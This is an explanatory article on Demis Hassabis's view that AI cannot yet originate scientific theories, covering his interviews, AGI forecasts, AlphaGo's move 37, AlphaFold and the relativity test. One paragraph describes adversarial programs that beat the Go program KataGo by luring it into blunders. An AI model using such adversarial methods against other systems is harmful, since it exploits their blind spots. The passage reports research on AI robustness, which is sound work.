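# Hassabis's claim that AI is not yet genuinely creative in science

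## What Hassabis said, and when

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, holds that present AI systems can solve scientific problems that people set them but cannot yet originate an important theory, hypothesis or conjecture, an ability he calls creativity. He gave his fullest statement of this view in September 2025, when David Friedberg interviewed him at the All-In Summit, a technology conference. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he said that AI today "doesn't have true creativity" and that "it can't come up with a new conjecture yet or new hypothesis." He added that it may be able to prove a statement that someone gives it but cannot produce a new idea or theory.

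When Friedberg asked what current systems lack, Hassabis compared good and great human scientists. He said both have technical ability, but "the great scientist is more creative" and might notice a pattern in another subject and apply it to the problem at hand. Hassabis thinks AI will be able to do this one day.

Hassabis treats the ability to originate a theory as one test of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the human-level AI that his company and its rivals are trying to build. So when he says that AI lacks this ability, he is also saying that AGI has not arrived, and he usually adds how many years away he thinks it is.

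### Hassabis's career

Introducing a conversation with Hassabis at Stanford, McDowell (2026) describes him as a chess prodigy who became a video game developer, then a neuroscientist, then an AI researcher. His neuroscience dissertation examined the link between memory and imagination. It showed that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that memory depends on, had trouble imagining new scenes as well as recalling old ones. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind with a plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else.

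AlphaGo and AlphaFold, two of Google DeepMind's systems, come up whenever Hassabis talks about creativity. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, in March 2016. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and it earned Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that he stepped down as chief executive on 5 August 2026 to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations. Hassabis told staff at the time that he believed artificial general intelligence (AGI) was close.

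He made most of the statements below as chief executive, while competing with OpenAI and Anthropic for customers and researchers. A strict standard for AGI helps someone in that position when a rival hints that it has reached AGI. But it also counts against his own products, and he has applied it to them.

### Language models, AGI, and posing a problem

These systems are mostly large language models, such as Google's Gemini or OpenAI's GPT models. A language model is a neural network that learns from an enormous amount of text by predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and to reason. It produces an answer piece by piece, based on the probability of each possible continuation. Hassabis explained in a December 2025 podcast, transcribed by Versolexis, that this probability does not measure the system's confidence in a whole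 statement. Newer models spend extra time working through a problem before they answer, and he judged them perhaps halfway to using that time reliably, for instance to check their own output.

A model's knowledge cut-off is the date after which nothing written enters its training data. The model can look up later material on the internet, but doing so doesn't change the model itself. Hassabis lists continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, among the things AGI still needs. Cut-offs also matter for testing whether a model can make discoveries. A current model can explain relativity because its training data contain many explanations of it, so its ability to explain the theory doesn't show whether it could have found it. At the All-In Summit, Hassabis therefore proposed giving a model a cut-off of 1901 and seeing whether it arrives at what Einstein published in 1905.

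AGI has no agreed definition. In *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, recorded at Davos in January 2026, Kantrowitz told Hassabis that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, finds the term under-defined and would like everyone to agree that the field has already passed AGI. Hassabis flatly disagreed. He said AGI should not become a marketing term, and he defined it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including the highest creativity. By that definition, a model could pass every physics exam and still not qualify as AGI.

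Hassabis's claim rests on the distinction between posing a problem and solving one. A conjecture is a mathematical statement that people believe is true but nobody has proved, and a hypothesis is a proposed explanation that observation or experiment can test. Someone has to formulate either one before anyone can prove or test it, and often a different person settles it.

AlphaFold is a good example of solving. Biologists had long known the question of how a given chain of amino acids folds into a protein. As Hassabis told his Stanford audience, they had also spent some 50 years working out about 150,000 structures by experiment, and the system could learn from those. It also had a clear objective. DeepMind then used AlphaFold to predict structures for some 200 million proteins. That was a huge amount of science, but people had chosen the question and knew what an answer would look like. At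 Davos Hassabis named protein folding among the achievements that do not meet his standard. Because he excludes the work that won him a Nobel Prize, the standard is harder to dismiss as a way of belittling competitors.

### The podcast attribution

Some attributions place the remark about great and good scientists on *Google DeepMind: The Podcast* in January 2026, but Moon FM's listing of the show's audio feed has no episode between 16 December 2025 and 10 March 2026. Hassabis was the guest on 16 December, but he made other points about creativity in that episode. The All-In transcript is the better source because it has the whole claim nearly word for word. The mix-up may come from the Davos interview, a live podcast recording in January 2026 on a related theme, which included a mention of Google DeepMind's own podcast.

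### The claim from January 2025 to October 2026

Hassabis expressed this view before the All-In Summit. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, an interview published on 23 January 2025 (Kantrowitz, 2025), he said that a benchmark he had always had in mind for AGI was whether systems could "invent their own hypotheses or conjectures about science, not just prove existing ones". He asked whether a program that plays Go at world-champion level could have invented Go, and whether a system could have reached relativity from the information Einstein had. He thought current systems were "still pretty far away" from that. He listed creativity as one of several missing abilities, along with reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory and consistency.

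By September 2025 Hassabis was giving the claim more prominence. When Friedberg asked which scientific breakthroughs excited him most, Hassabis himself brought up what AI could not do. He used the phrase "true creativity" and made the comparison of scientists in this conversation. As a partial explanation, he said the systems lacked the reasoning needed for an intuitive leap, and that he would bet one or two breakthroughs were still necessary. He also dismissed as nonsense competitors' habit of describing their models as PhD-level intelligences, since the same models could make mistakes in school mathematics.

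Taken literally, the September wording is too strong. A simple program can string together mathematical statements that nobody has written down before, and some of them will be true and unproved. Hassabis's examples (relativity and the game of Go) show that he did not mean that sort of novelty, but the sentence people quote does not mention importance.

The December podcast gives the best evidence of whether Hassabis thinks the gap is permanent. Its host, the mathematician Hannah Fry, asked whether there were things that machines would never be able to do. Hassabis replied that the way to find out is to build AGI, compare it with the human mind and see what is left over: "Maybe that's creativity, maybe it's emotions, maybe it's dreaming." But when pressed for a guess, he said he supposes that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, may be able to model everything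 in the universe, and that he works on that basis until physics shows otherwise. He therefore means the "yet" seriously. He also described how the gap might close. He said current language models resemble AlphaGo, which began from records of human games. A later kind might resemble its successor AlphaZero, which learned from scratch by playing itself, and might start discovering knowledge in the same way. He thought that would be harder in science than in a game, and that a reliable AlphaGo-like system should come first.

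Hassabis gave two interviews in January 2026. In the one with CNBC, according to a summary in Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026), he spoke at length about language models' poor understanding of the physical world and about world models, which might improve it. A world model is an internal model of how things behave, which a system can use to predict what would happen. He also said that inventing something is about 100 times harder than copying it. He was talking about Chinese AI companies, which in his view had shown that they could catch up with the leaders but not yet that they could innovate beyond them. He draws much the same distinction when he talks about machines.

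At Davos, Hassabis returned to creativity and set a higher standard for it. AI would now have to produce "a breakthrough conjecture" or a new theory of physics on the scale of general relativity, and he said existing systems were "nowhere near that". By then, AI systems were solving some of the many open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Hassabis thought this was good work, but said that it "doesn't matter how many Erdős problems you solve" and that true invention, or what the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan could do, was different.

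This wording fixes the weakness in the September version, because "breakthrough" rules out trivial conjectures, but it also makes the claim much harder to refute. In September, a single interesting hypothesis from a machine would have looked like a counterexample. Under the Davos wording, a machine-made conjecture counts only if experts come to regard it as a breakthrough, which can take years, and solved problems don't count, however many there are. His tone also hardened, from "pretty far away" to "nowhere near", over twelve months in which, by his own account, the models had improved a great deal.

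Reports from later in the year, including 程's article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026), date Hassabis's proposal of an "Einstein test" to February 2026. He had described the same experiment at the All-In Summit five months earlier, and had raised the question behind it in January 2025. The scope may have been new in February, since in 程's account the machine has to reproduce Einstein's other 1905 papers as well as special relativity.

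By early summer Hassabis's tone had changed, though more about the pace of AI than about creativity. He closed a Google event by saying that people would look back on this time as the "foothills of the singularity", meaning the start of the new era he expects AGI to bring. At Stanford that same week, he explained that AI agents, which use software tools and carry out tasks with some independence, had become useful in people's work, and that several developments had come earlier than he expected. He said only briefly of creativity that AlphaGo's unfamiliar strategies in 2016 had at least been "a novel idea", and that there were "more levels of creativity than that". He was not asked how many of those levels AI had reached since then, and he did not say.

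图灵人工智能's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), a Chinese article published on 13 June, attributes to Hassabis the view that AI's next hurdle is to begin asking questions rather than answering ever more complicated ones, a distinction he had drawn before. Later that month he spoke to Reed Albergotti of the news site Semafor at the Cannes advertising festival. According to another Chinese article from June, AI科技大本营's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026), he doubted that systems which improve themselves through text and code alone would lead to AGI, because intelligence has to grasp the physical world. He connected this with his 2007 research on the hippocampus and described human imagination as a kind of physics simulator. If he is right about that, the two things he finds missing in AI, creativity and an understanding of the physical world, may be closely related, though he has suggested this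 link more than argued for it.

The latest dated statement is an interview Hassabis gave to Ben Cohen of the *Wall Street Journal*, which other outlets were reporting by 22 October 2026. He had again shortened his estimate for the arrival of AGI, to two or three years, but had not lowered his standard for it. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026) reports him as saying that AGI will have to differ from today's models by thinking consistently and offering original ideas. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* says he still proposes the Einstein test as the measure. According to 程, he regards the industry's race for high scores on fixed sets of questions as tuning performance on narrow tasks. One of the first things he would like to do with AGI is sit down with it and some great human scientists to work out the next level of physics.

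The interview predates the AI-made mathematical proofs of November 2026, so it cannot show what he makes of them.

### His forecasts for AGI

*从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), gives the fullest account of his forecasts from spring and autumn 2026. The table lists those forecasts alongside the earlier ones. The fourth column is calculated by simple addition.

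| Date | Occasion | Forecast for AGI | Implied years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Interview in London | Three to five years | 2028–2030 | Kantrowitz |
| September 2025 | All-In Summit | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 | The Singju Post |
| December 2025 | Google DeepMind's podcast | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 | Versolexis |
| January 2026 | CNBC | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 | Stellar Moments |
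| January 2026 | Davos | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 | Kantrowitz |
| April 2026 | Interview | Very likely within five years | By 2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
| June 2026 | Stanford | About 2030, give or take a year | 2029–2031 | McDowell |
| October 2026 | *Wall Street Journal* | Two to three years | 2028–2029 | 澎湃新闻 |

Hassabis's forecast was three to five years in January 2025. He had lengthened it by that September, and he kept to the longer estimate through January 2026 before shortening it in the spring. His October forecast of two to three years falls inside the window he gave in January 2025. The October coverage instead presented the forecast as steadily shortening. In 程's telling, Hassabis said five to ten years for a long time, moved to three to five early in 2026 and has now reached two to three. His actual expectation may have moved less than the figures did, because these are spoken answers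 in round numbers and a date near 2030 lies within or just at the edge of every forecast before October.

At Stanford, Hassabis cited agents and tool use as reasons for his shorter estimate. 澎湃新闻 names progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs, as one basis for the October figure. Both are cases of AI doing useful work on problems that people have chosen. He does not report in any of these statements that a system has come closer to originating a theory, the ability he had called far out of reach at Davos. But his definition of AGI includes that ability, so his October forecast implies that it will arrive by about 2029. He may be extrapolating from the general speed of progress, or counting on the one or two breakthroughs he has long said are still needed.

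## What he means by creativity

Hassabis gave his fullest definition of creativity in a conversation with James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, published as Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*. He said that solving a difficult problem is useful and impressive, but that true creativity would mean coming up with a "beautiful or meaningful conjecture". One of his examples was the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. By this definition, Riemann was creative when he proposed the hypothesis, but proving it would count as solving a problem, however hard the proof.

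Hassabis had already ranked the two abilities this way in July 2025, when he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*) that a really good conjecture is harder to come up with than to solve. He thought AI might eventually settle a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems each with a million-dollar prize. But he wanted to see it produce a conjecture that a mathematician of Terence Tao's standing would recognise as a deep question. So he didn't count solving even the most famous problems as creativity, well before he dismissed the Erdős problems at Davos.

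### Interpolation, extrapolation and invention

Hassabis sorts creativity into three levels. Two of them take their names from mathematics, where interpolation, his lowest level, means estimating a value between known points, and extrapolation means estimating one beyond them. In their essay *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (2026), Jeremy Budd, a mathematician, and Tim Scarfe, who runs the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, trace the scheme to a talk Hassabis gave on a panel at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023.

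Interpolation produces a new instance of something that appears many times in the system's training data. An image generator interpolates when it creates a harbour scene nobody has painted, in a style it learned from thousands of paintings. At Davos, Hassabis called this kind of work in the arts "pastiche".

Extrapolation goes beyond the examples while the rules and the goal stay the same. His standard case is AlphaGo, which found strategies no human had played in a game whose rules people had set long before.

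Invention means creating a new theory or game, such as general relativity or Go. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that the equivalent in the arts would be creating a new genre, as Picasso and Mozart did. When he says that AI has no true creativity, he means that it has not reached this level. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*, reports that Hassabis drew the same distinction in June 2026, saying that a truly creative system would form a new concept that does more than extrapolate from what humans know.

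The levels explain why he can describe AlphaGo as creative on one occasion and deny that AI is creative on another. In November 2015, four months before the match against Lee Sedol, he said in a lecture that machines were a long way from being truly creative, though he didn't think it impossible, according to the Royal Television Society's account, *Will smart machines out-create us?* He also said that humans have "aesthetic judgement". In September 2018 he gave a lecture on how far computers had developed creativity, and Charles Saumarez Smith, writing on his blog, recalled the unexpected moves at Go as the main evidence. The match had persuaded Hassabis that machines could reach the middle level, but he did not lower his standard for the top one.

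### How AlphaGo found move 37

Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no computer can examine them all. AlphaGo made the problem manageable with two kinds of neural network and a search procedure.

Hassabis (2026) recounts in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo learned from games between human experts which moves were plausible, then improved by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. Its policy network took a board position and gave each possible move a probability, and its value network estimated how likely each side was to win from that position.

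The search procedure, called Monte Carlo tree search, used both. The possible continuations of a game form a tree, with a branch for every move and further branches for every reply. The search repeatedly follows a path down this tree. At each position it takes the move *a* with the highest score on this formula:

*Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

Here *P*(*a*) is the policy network's probability for the move, *n*(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried it, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried any move from that position. *Q*(*a*) is the average result of the earlier tries, and *c* is a constant that controls how widely the search explores. When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo evaluated that position by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game. It then used that evaluation to update *Q* for every move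 that led there. When its thinking time ran out, it played the move it had tried most often.

This formula can lead the search to choose a strange move. At first the search mostly tries moves that the policy network rates as probable. But √*N* keeps growing as the search goes on, so even a move with a very small *P* can eventually be tried. If the resulting positions look good, *Q* rises and the search returns to that move more often.

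Move 37, in the second game against Lee Sedol, had a very small *P*. DeepMind said afterwards that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo played it because its search rated the resulting positions higher than those from more familiar moves. Professional commentators first took it for a mistake. About a hundred moves later the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place, and AlphaGo won the game.

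The one-in-10,000 figure measures how unusual the move was by human standards, not how good it was. Many terrible moves have equally low probabilities. The evidence that the move was good came from the search, and later from the result. Budd and Scarfe point out that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, plays far worse with the search switched off, when it relies only on the network's initial output.

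AlphaZero also showed that a system can get this far without human examples. Hassabis described its training in a lecture at Cambridge in March 2025, which The Singju Post transcribed as *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with AI*. A first version that knows only the rules plays some 100,000 games against itself, more or less at random. Those games train a second version to predict likely moves and likely winners. If the second version wins at least 55 per cent of a 100-game match against the first, it replaces the first and generates the next set of games. After 17 or 18 rounds, in a day or less, the system is stronger than a world champion. In chess it developed a style of sacrificing pieces to keep the rest mobile, and Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said it had influenced his play.

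### Why inventing Go would count for more

Hassabis calls move 37 a glimpse of AI's potential, and says that true invention would mean creating a game "as deep and elegant, and as worthy of study as Go". He doesn't explain at length why this is so much harder, but he gives most of the reason when he describes which problems suit present methods. In his conversation with Manyika, he named three conditions: the problem should involve searching a vast number of combinations; there should be enough data to learn the structure of that space, or a simulator that can generate data; and there should be a clear objective, such as winning, that the system can try to maximise.

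Inventing a game meets the first condition, since there are endless possible sets of rules. It partly meets the second, because a computer can simulate play under any given rules. The third is the obstacle, because nobody knows how to calculate whether people will still find a game beautiful after studying it for two thousand years. A program can check that a game ends, that neither side always wins and that skilled players beat unskilled ones. These tests are useful, but a dull game can pass all of them.

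This difficulty did not arise for AlphaGo. The rules of Go define which moves are legal and the final position determines who won, so AlphaGo could discover an excellent move without assessing what makes Go worth playing.

### AlphaFold and the posed problem

Protein folding met all three conditions. A typical protein could in principle take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes. Biologists had enough known structures for a network to learn which shapes were plausible, and they could score predictions precisely.

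The scoring came from CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. Its organisers obtain about 100 protein structures that experimenters have just determined but not yet published. They give the teams only the amino acid sequences, then compare each predicted shape with the real one. Experimenters had told DeepMind that a prediction would be useful to them if it scored about 90, which meant placing atoms to within roughly an atom's width. AlphaFold 2 reached that accuracy in 2020, and the organisers declared the problem solved.

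People had also decided in advance how to measure AlphaFold's success, and they already had the correct answers for the contest proteins. Its structures were new, and three million researchers now use them, but the system didn't have to decide that the shapes of proteins mattered.

Hassabis himself chose to work on protein folding. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell introduced, he said he first heard of the problem as a student at Cambridge, from a friend who talked about it obsessively in the pub. He came to see it as what he calls a "root node" problem, one whose solution opens up whole new branches of research. In his own terms, choosing it took the kind of judgement he says machines lack. He therefore ranks achievements by what they demand of their creators rather than by how useful they are, and AlphaFold has probably helped more scientists than most original hypotheses ever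 will.

### The relativity test

Hassabis has given several cut-off dates for his test of whether a model could rediscover relativity, and they fall into two versions.

In the version he gave at the All-In Summit, a model with a knowledge cut-off of 1901 has to come up with special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space, time and motion. It would have to revise the basic ideas about space and time in the nineteenth-century physics it was trained on. On Fridman's podcast, he moved the cut-off to 1900 and asked for general relativity as well.

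The other version aims only at general relativity, the 1915 theory that explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. He gave a cut-off of 1910 in the Manyika conversation and 1911 in the *Fireside Chat* at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in February 2026. With either cut-off, a model would have access to Einstein's work on special relativity, but it would have to work out that gravity needed a new theory too, and then build one.

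Hassabis treats both versions as evidence of the ability to make an intuitive leap to a new theory, but they require rather different leaps. A model might be able to reinterpret known results about light and motion but not extend a recent theory to gravity. He said that today's systems would fail in both cases.

The test's result would be easier to judge than a new breakthrough by a machine, because physicists have had a century to assess relativity and agree that it is important. But Hassabis does not say what the examiners would ask the model. If they asked it to reconcile the known laws of light with the known laws of motion, they would already have picked out the problem. The model might then pass without doing what he considers hardest, which is choosing the question.

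### Taste, analogy and intuitive leaps

"Asking the right question is the hardest part of science," Hassabis told Manyika. He calls the ability to do this "taste", meaning judgement about which questions and ideas are worth pursuing. He told Fridman that taste is what sets great scientists apart from good ones.

At the Indian Institute of Science, Hassabis divided taste into intuition and creativity. This makes his terms a little circular, since he also explains creativity partly by taste, but he has said more about intuition. He regards it as implicit knowledge that the brain builds up through experience and that a person can't put into words. Ramanujan reached results without working through intermediate steps and thought the results came from a divine source. Hassabis thinks an ordinary process produced them, and that an AI system could eventually model it.

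He also puts great weight on analogy. The scientists and thinkers he most admires, among them Aristotle and Leonardo da Vinci, moved freely between subjects, and he expects the largest advances of the next ten to twenty years to come from combining distant fields. He cites DeepMind as an example, since it began as a mixture of neuroscience, engineering and machine learning. He advised the students in Bangalore to become expert in at least two areas and look for connections between them.

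Hassabis gave his most exact account of a good hypothesis in the Fridman interview. He said a hypothesis should split the space of possible explanations in two, so that scientists learn something valuable whether it proves true or false, and should be falsifiable with the technology available. Information theory explains why an even split is useful. A test with two equally likely outcomes yields one bit of information, and 20 such tests can single out one explanation from about a million. A test whose result is 99 per cent certain beforehand yields only about 0.08 bits on average.

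This is good advice for designing experiments, but it fits his favourite examples badly. Before 1905, relativity was not on any list of explanations that physicists could have halved with a test. Einstein added it, and most other physicists would have thought it improbable. Choosing well among known hypotheses and thinking of a new one are separate skills, and a system might have one without the other.

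### What he thinks AI is missing

Hassabis concedes that scientists don't fully understand how this kind of creativity works even in people, so his list of what AI lacks is a set of educated guesses about why it isn't yet creative in this way. He told Fridman that a simple search on top of a model would not be enough.

One item is continual learning, since today's large models stop learning when training ends. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that nobody has yet solved this for large models, although AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that taught itself from scratch, kept adding to what it already knew within the game of Go. Continual learning is connected to taste because a scientist who has spent a year on a failed idea judges the next one differently.

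Hassabis says that he learned much about taste from Eleanor Maguire, who supervised his doctorate, but that scientists can only develop it fully by doing research themselves. He thinks machines will likewise need to run experiments. AlphaZero got something like this experience in board games through self-play, which let it try millions of moves and learn from the result of each game. Results in scientific research are rarely as quick or clear. In the same conversation, Govindan Rangarajan, the institute's director, said that training a model on many people's ratings tends to average out their judgement, so he would instead apprentice it to a single master scientist who corrected it constantly.

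Hassabis's idea of creativity also includes imagination, which he described at Cannes in June 2026 as "a type of simulation." His research on the hippocampus had suggested that the mechanism that reconstructs memories also recombines pieces of them into something new. He designed video games in a similar way, by picturing a child at the screen and working out where that child would get stuck. He believes that a system that understands the physical world could run such simulations for science, much as Einstein imagined trains travelling near the speed of light.

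Limited physical understanding is a better explanation for why AI might fail to discover relativity than for why it might fail to find a good conjecture about prime numbers. Ramanujan's discoveries about numbers, for example, owed little to any picture of physical objects. Hassabis thinks mathematics has a structure that can be learned because people developed it to describe the real world, but this only partly answers the objection.

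### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Philosophers classified creativity long before Hassabis did. The best-known scheme, by the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, has three types. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within a conceptual space, a set of rules and ideas that people already accept. Transformational creativity changes the space itself, so that people can think of things that made no sense before. In *Three Types of Creativity*, du Sautoy recalls encountering Boden's ideas while serving on a Royal Society committee on machine learning.

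Budd and Scarfe classify AlphaGo's creativity as exploratory. It found new possibilities within Go but could not go beyond the game. Exploratory creativity closely matches Hassabis's middle level. His example of relativity matches transformational creativity, since Einstein changed what physicists meant by space and time.

The other parts of the two schemes don't correspond. Interpolation stays close to known examples, whereas a combination can bring together ideas nobody had thought to connect. The great scientists Hassabis describes carry a pattern from one subject to another. Boden's scheme classes this as combinational work, but Hassabis puts it at the top of his. He does not look down on recombination in general. In *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis Says Google’s Still Winning AI Talent* (2026), a transcript of his Cannes interview, he says human creators also remix everything they have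 learned and experienced.

Conjectures are harder to classify. In 1742 Christian Goldbach proposed, in essence, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have considered the question deep for centuries, but anyone who knows what a prime is can understand it, and it changed no mathematical concepts. Boden would class it as exploratory, whereas Hassabis would class a conjecture of that quality as an invention, on the same level as a new theory of gravity. His highest level thus includes very different kinds of achievement, and a machine could plausibly reach some of them years before the others.

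### Five requirements in one word

Under the usual academic definition, a creative product must be new and valuable. Boden adds that it must be surprising, and the philosopher Marta Halina adopts her definition in a paper on AlphaGo. Hassabis's examples imply three more requirements: the creator must choose the question, the idea must change basic concepts, and the creator must work without direction. The table shows how his examples fare on these criteria.

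| Case | New | Valuable | Chose the question | Changed basic concepts | Worked without direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image in a familiar style | Yes | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| Move 37 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only within the game |
| AlphaFold's structures | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| A deep conjecture | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Usually |
| A game as deep as Go | Yes | Yes | Depends on the request | Yes | Depends on the request |
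| Relativity from old texts | New to the system | Yes | Depends on the request | Yes | Depends on the request |

Choosing the question matters less in his tests than his definition suggests. If somebody asked a system for a game as good as Go and it produced one, Hassabis would surely accept the result, even though a person had posed the problem. The same is true of his relativity test. His tests all require the system to recognise a good answer without being given a score. It is more useful to define his standard this way than by the contrast between posing and solving problems, because almost any discovery can be seen as the solution to some broader problem.

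The contrast between posing a question and answering it is also too sharp, because answering can be creative. A mathematician who proves a hard theorem may have to invent concepts along the way, and those concepts can matter more than the theorem.

On working without direction, Hassabis asks less of AI than some theorists do. He wants the idea to come from the system, but he has never said that the system must care about it. Budd and Scarfe discuss the psychologist Mark Runco, who accepts that AI has produced new and effective things but thinks creators must also be authentic and act with intent. He says a system shows only "pseudo-creativity" if it neither finds its problems nor has any motive of its own to solve them. Budd and Scarfe object that nobody calls what a jet does "pseudo-flying" because it flies differently from an albatross.

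In his March 2026 article, Hassabis wrote that the AI co-scientist built by his company, Google DeepMind, had independently reached a hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers had spent years developing. He also credited AlphaEvolve, the company's system for writing and improving computer programs, with its own Move 37 moment for finding a new way to multiply matrices. A few paragraphs later, he said that true invention would require something more. If he stands by all of this, he can only mean that AI produces no hypotheses as deep as those he has in mind.

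### Most scientists would fail

Hassabis's examples of creative people are Einstein, Newton, Bohr, Feynman and Ramanujan. Nearly all working scientists would fail a test based on them. Thousands of physicists in 1905 could read the same journals as Einstein, but they did not publish special relativity. It seems odd to say that a machine isn't truly creative because it can't do what almost no human has done.

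At Davos, Kantrowitz suggested to Hassabis that a system able to do all these things would be a superintelligence. Hassabis disagreed, arguing that individual people have come up with new theories, so a system with all of the brain's cognitive abilities must be able to do so too. He reserves the word "superintelligence" for systems that can do things no human could, such as thinking in 14 dimensions or taking in data directly from weather satellites.

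This defence of his definition of AGI works up to a point. He has always set the standard by what the human mind can do at its best, and he is entitled to a demanding definition as long as he applies it consistently. But he wants a single system that could match both Einstein in physics and Mozart in composition. No individual human has ever done that, so he is comparing one machine with the record of the whole species.

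The reply also doesn't show that AI falls short of ordinary scientists. Hassabis's contrast between good and great scientists allows that an AI system may already form hypotheses as well as a typical researcher. And because breakthroughs are so rare among people, a few years without one from a machine is weak evidence that machines can't produce them. His standard is even harder to meet because he told Manyika that he would want several examples before he even considered a system a candidate for AGI.

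### Silver's view of move 37

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, disagrees with Hassabis about how creative the system's play already was. In an interview for MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019), he called move 37 an example of something being creative. He also said that a system like AlphaZero, which builds up its own knowledge from scratch, is "almost the essence of creativity". Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's opponent, had thought of it as a machine that calculated probabilities, but when he saw the move he decided that AlphaGo was surely creative.

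Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of "creative". Hassabis also calls move 37 creative, in the sense of his middle level, and Silver does not suggest that AlphaZero could have invented chess. But they also differ on substance. Silver describes learning by self-play as "a million mini-discoveries, one after another", and he hopes that this process can lead to major breakthroughs. If he is right, getting from a new strategy to a new theory may only require more of the same process in a richer setting. Hassabis has hopes for that approach too, but he expects invention to need something extra.

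The record of Go programs gives Hassabis some support. Halina notes that AlphaGo could not play even mild variants of the game without retraining, and argues that it lacked the general understanding that lets a person apply an insight to a new problem. Budd and Scarfe cite work from 2022 in which researchers led by Adam Gleave trained programs that beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than AlphaGo, in up to 97 per cent of games. These programs played Go badly but led KataGo into serious blunders, and a human expert could learn the method. Further training of KataGo helped, but the attack still worked 17.5 per cent of the time. A program can evidently find better moves than any human and still misjudge positions that a person would understand.

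These results concern programs built for one game, so they don't show what a more general system could do with the same learning method. Silver acknowledged this limitation in 2019, saying that if someone changed the rules of a game, a human would not need another 2,000 years to work out how to play it.

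## The argument from Einstein's discovery of relativity

Relativity is Hassabis's main example of creativity and also the basis of a theoretical argument that language models cannot originate theories. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published that argument in January 2026 as *LLMs can't jump*. Judging it requires knowing what Einstein added to the physics of his day. His contributions in 1905 and 1915 were quite different, so the tasks also differ between Hassabis's earlier and later cut-offs.

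### What physicists knew by 1901

By 1901 physicists had most of the equations of special relativity but not the theory. James Clerk Maxwell's equations, from the 1860s, described electricity, magnetism and light together, and implied that light travels at a fixed speed *c*, about 300,000 kilometres a second. Most physicists took this to be its speed relative to the ether, a medium they believed filled all space. The Earth moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, so light should have seemed to travel slightly faster in some directions than in others.

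Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the difference in 1887. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along perpendicular paths and recombined them to produce a pattern of bright and dark bands. Motion through the ether should have shifted the pattern by about 0.4 of a band as the apparatus turned, but the shift they found was less than a twentieth of that.

The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and supposed that moving objects shrink slightly along their direction of motion. In 1895 he also introduced what he called local time. For a system moving at speed *v*, he replaced the time *t* with

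*t*′ = *t* − *vx*/*c*²

where *x* is the position along the direction of motion. Maxwell's equations then kept almost the same form in the moving system. Lorentz regarded local time as a mathematical aid and went on treating *t* as the true time.

In 1900 Henri Poincaré gave local time a physical meaning. He considered two people who set their clocks by exchanging light signals, assuming that the signals take equally long in each direction. If both people are moving through the ether at speed *v*, one signal actually takes longer than the other, so the clocks disagree by *vL*/*c*², where *L* is the distance between them. Lorentz's formula gives exactly this difference. For clocks 300 kilometres apart, moving at the Earth's orbital speed, the difference is a ten-millionth of a second. Poincaré had already argued in 1898 that people have no direct intuition of whether two distant events are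 simultaneous.

In 1905 Einstein started from two postulates: the laws of physics are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity, and so is the speed of light in a vacuum. From these he derived

*t*′ = (*t* − *vx*/*c*²) / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

Einstein also decided that *t*′ was the time for the moving observer, as real as anyone else's, which made the ether unnecessary.

Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, proposes a version of Hassabis's test that gives an AI all the scientific data available up to 1905. He doubts that it would find special relativity, because language models recombine what they have learned, whereas Einstein had to abandon the existing framework. The history supports this only in part. Einstein did abandon universal time, but he kept Maxwell's equations, and Poincaré's doubts about simultaneity were already in print. Einstein took an existing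 piece of mathematics more literally than its inventor had. A model with a 1905 cut-off might also have a much easier task than one with a 1901 cut-off, because Lorentz published an improved version of his equations in 1904 and Poincaré corrected it in June 1905.

### What physicists knew by 1911

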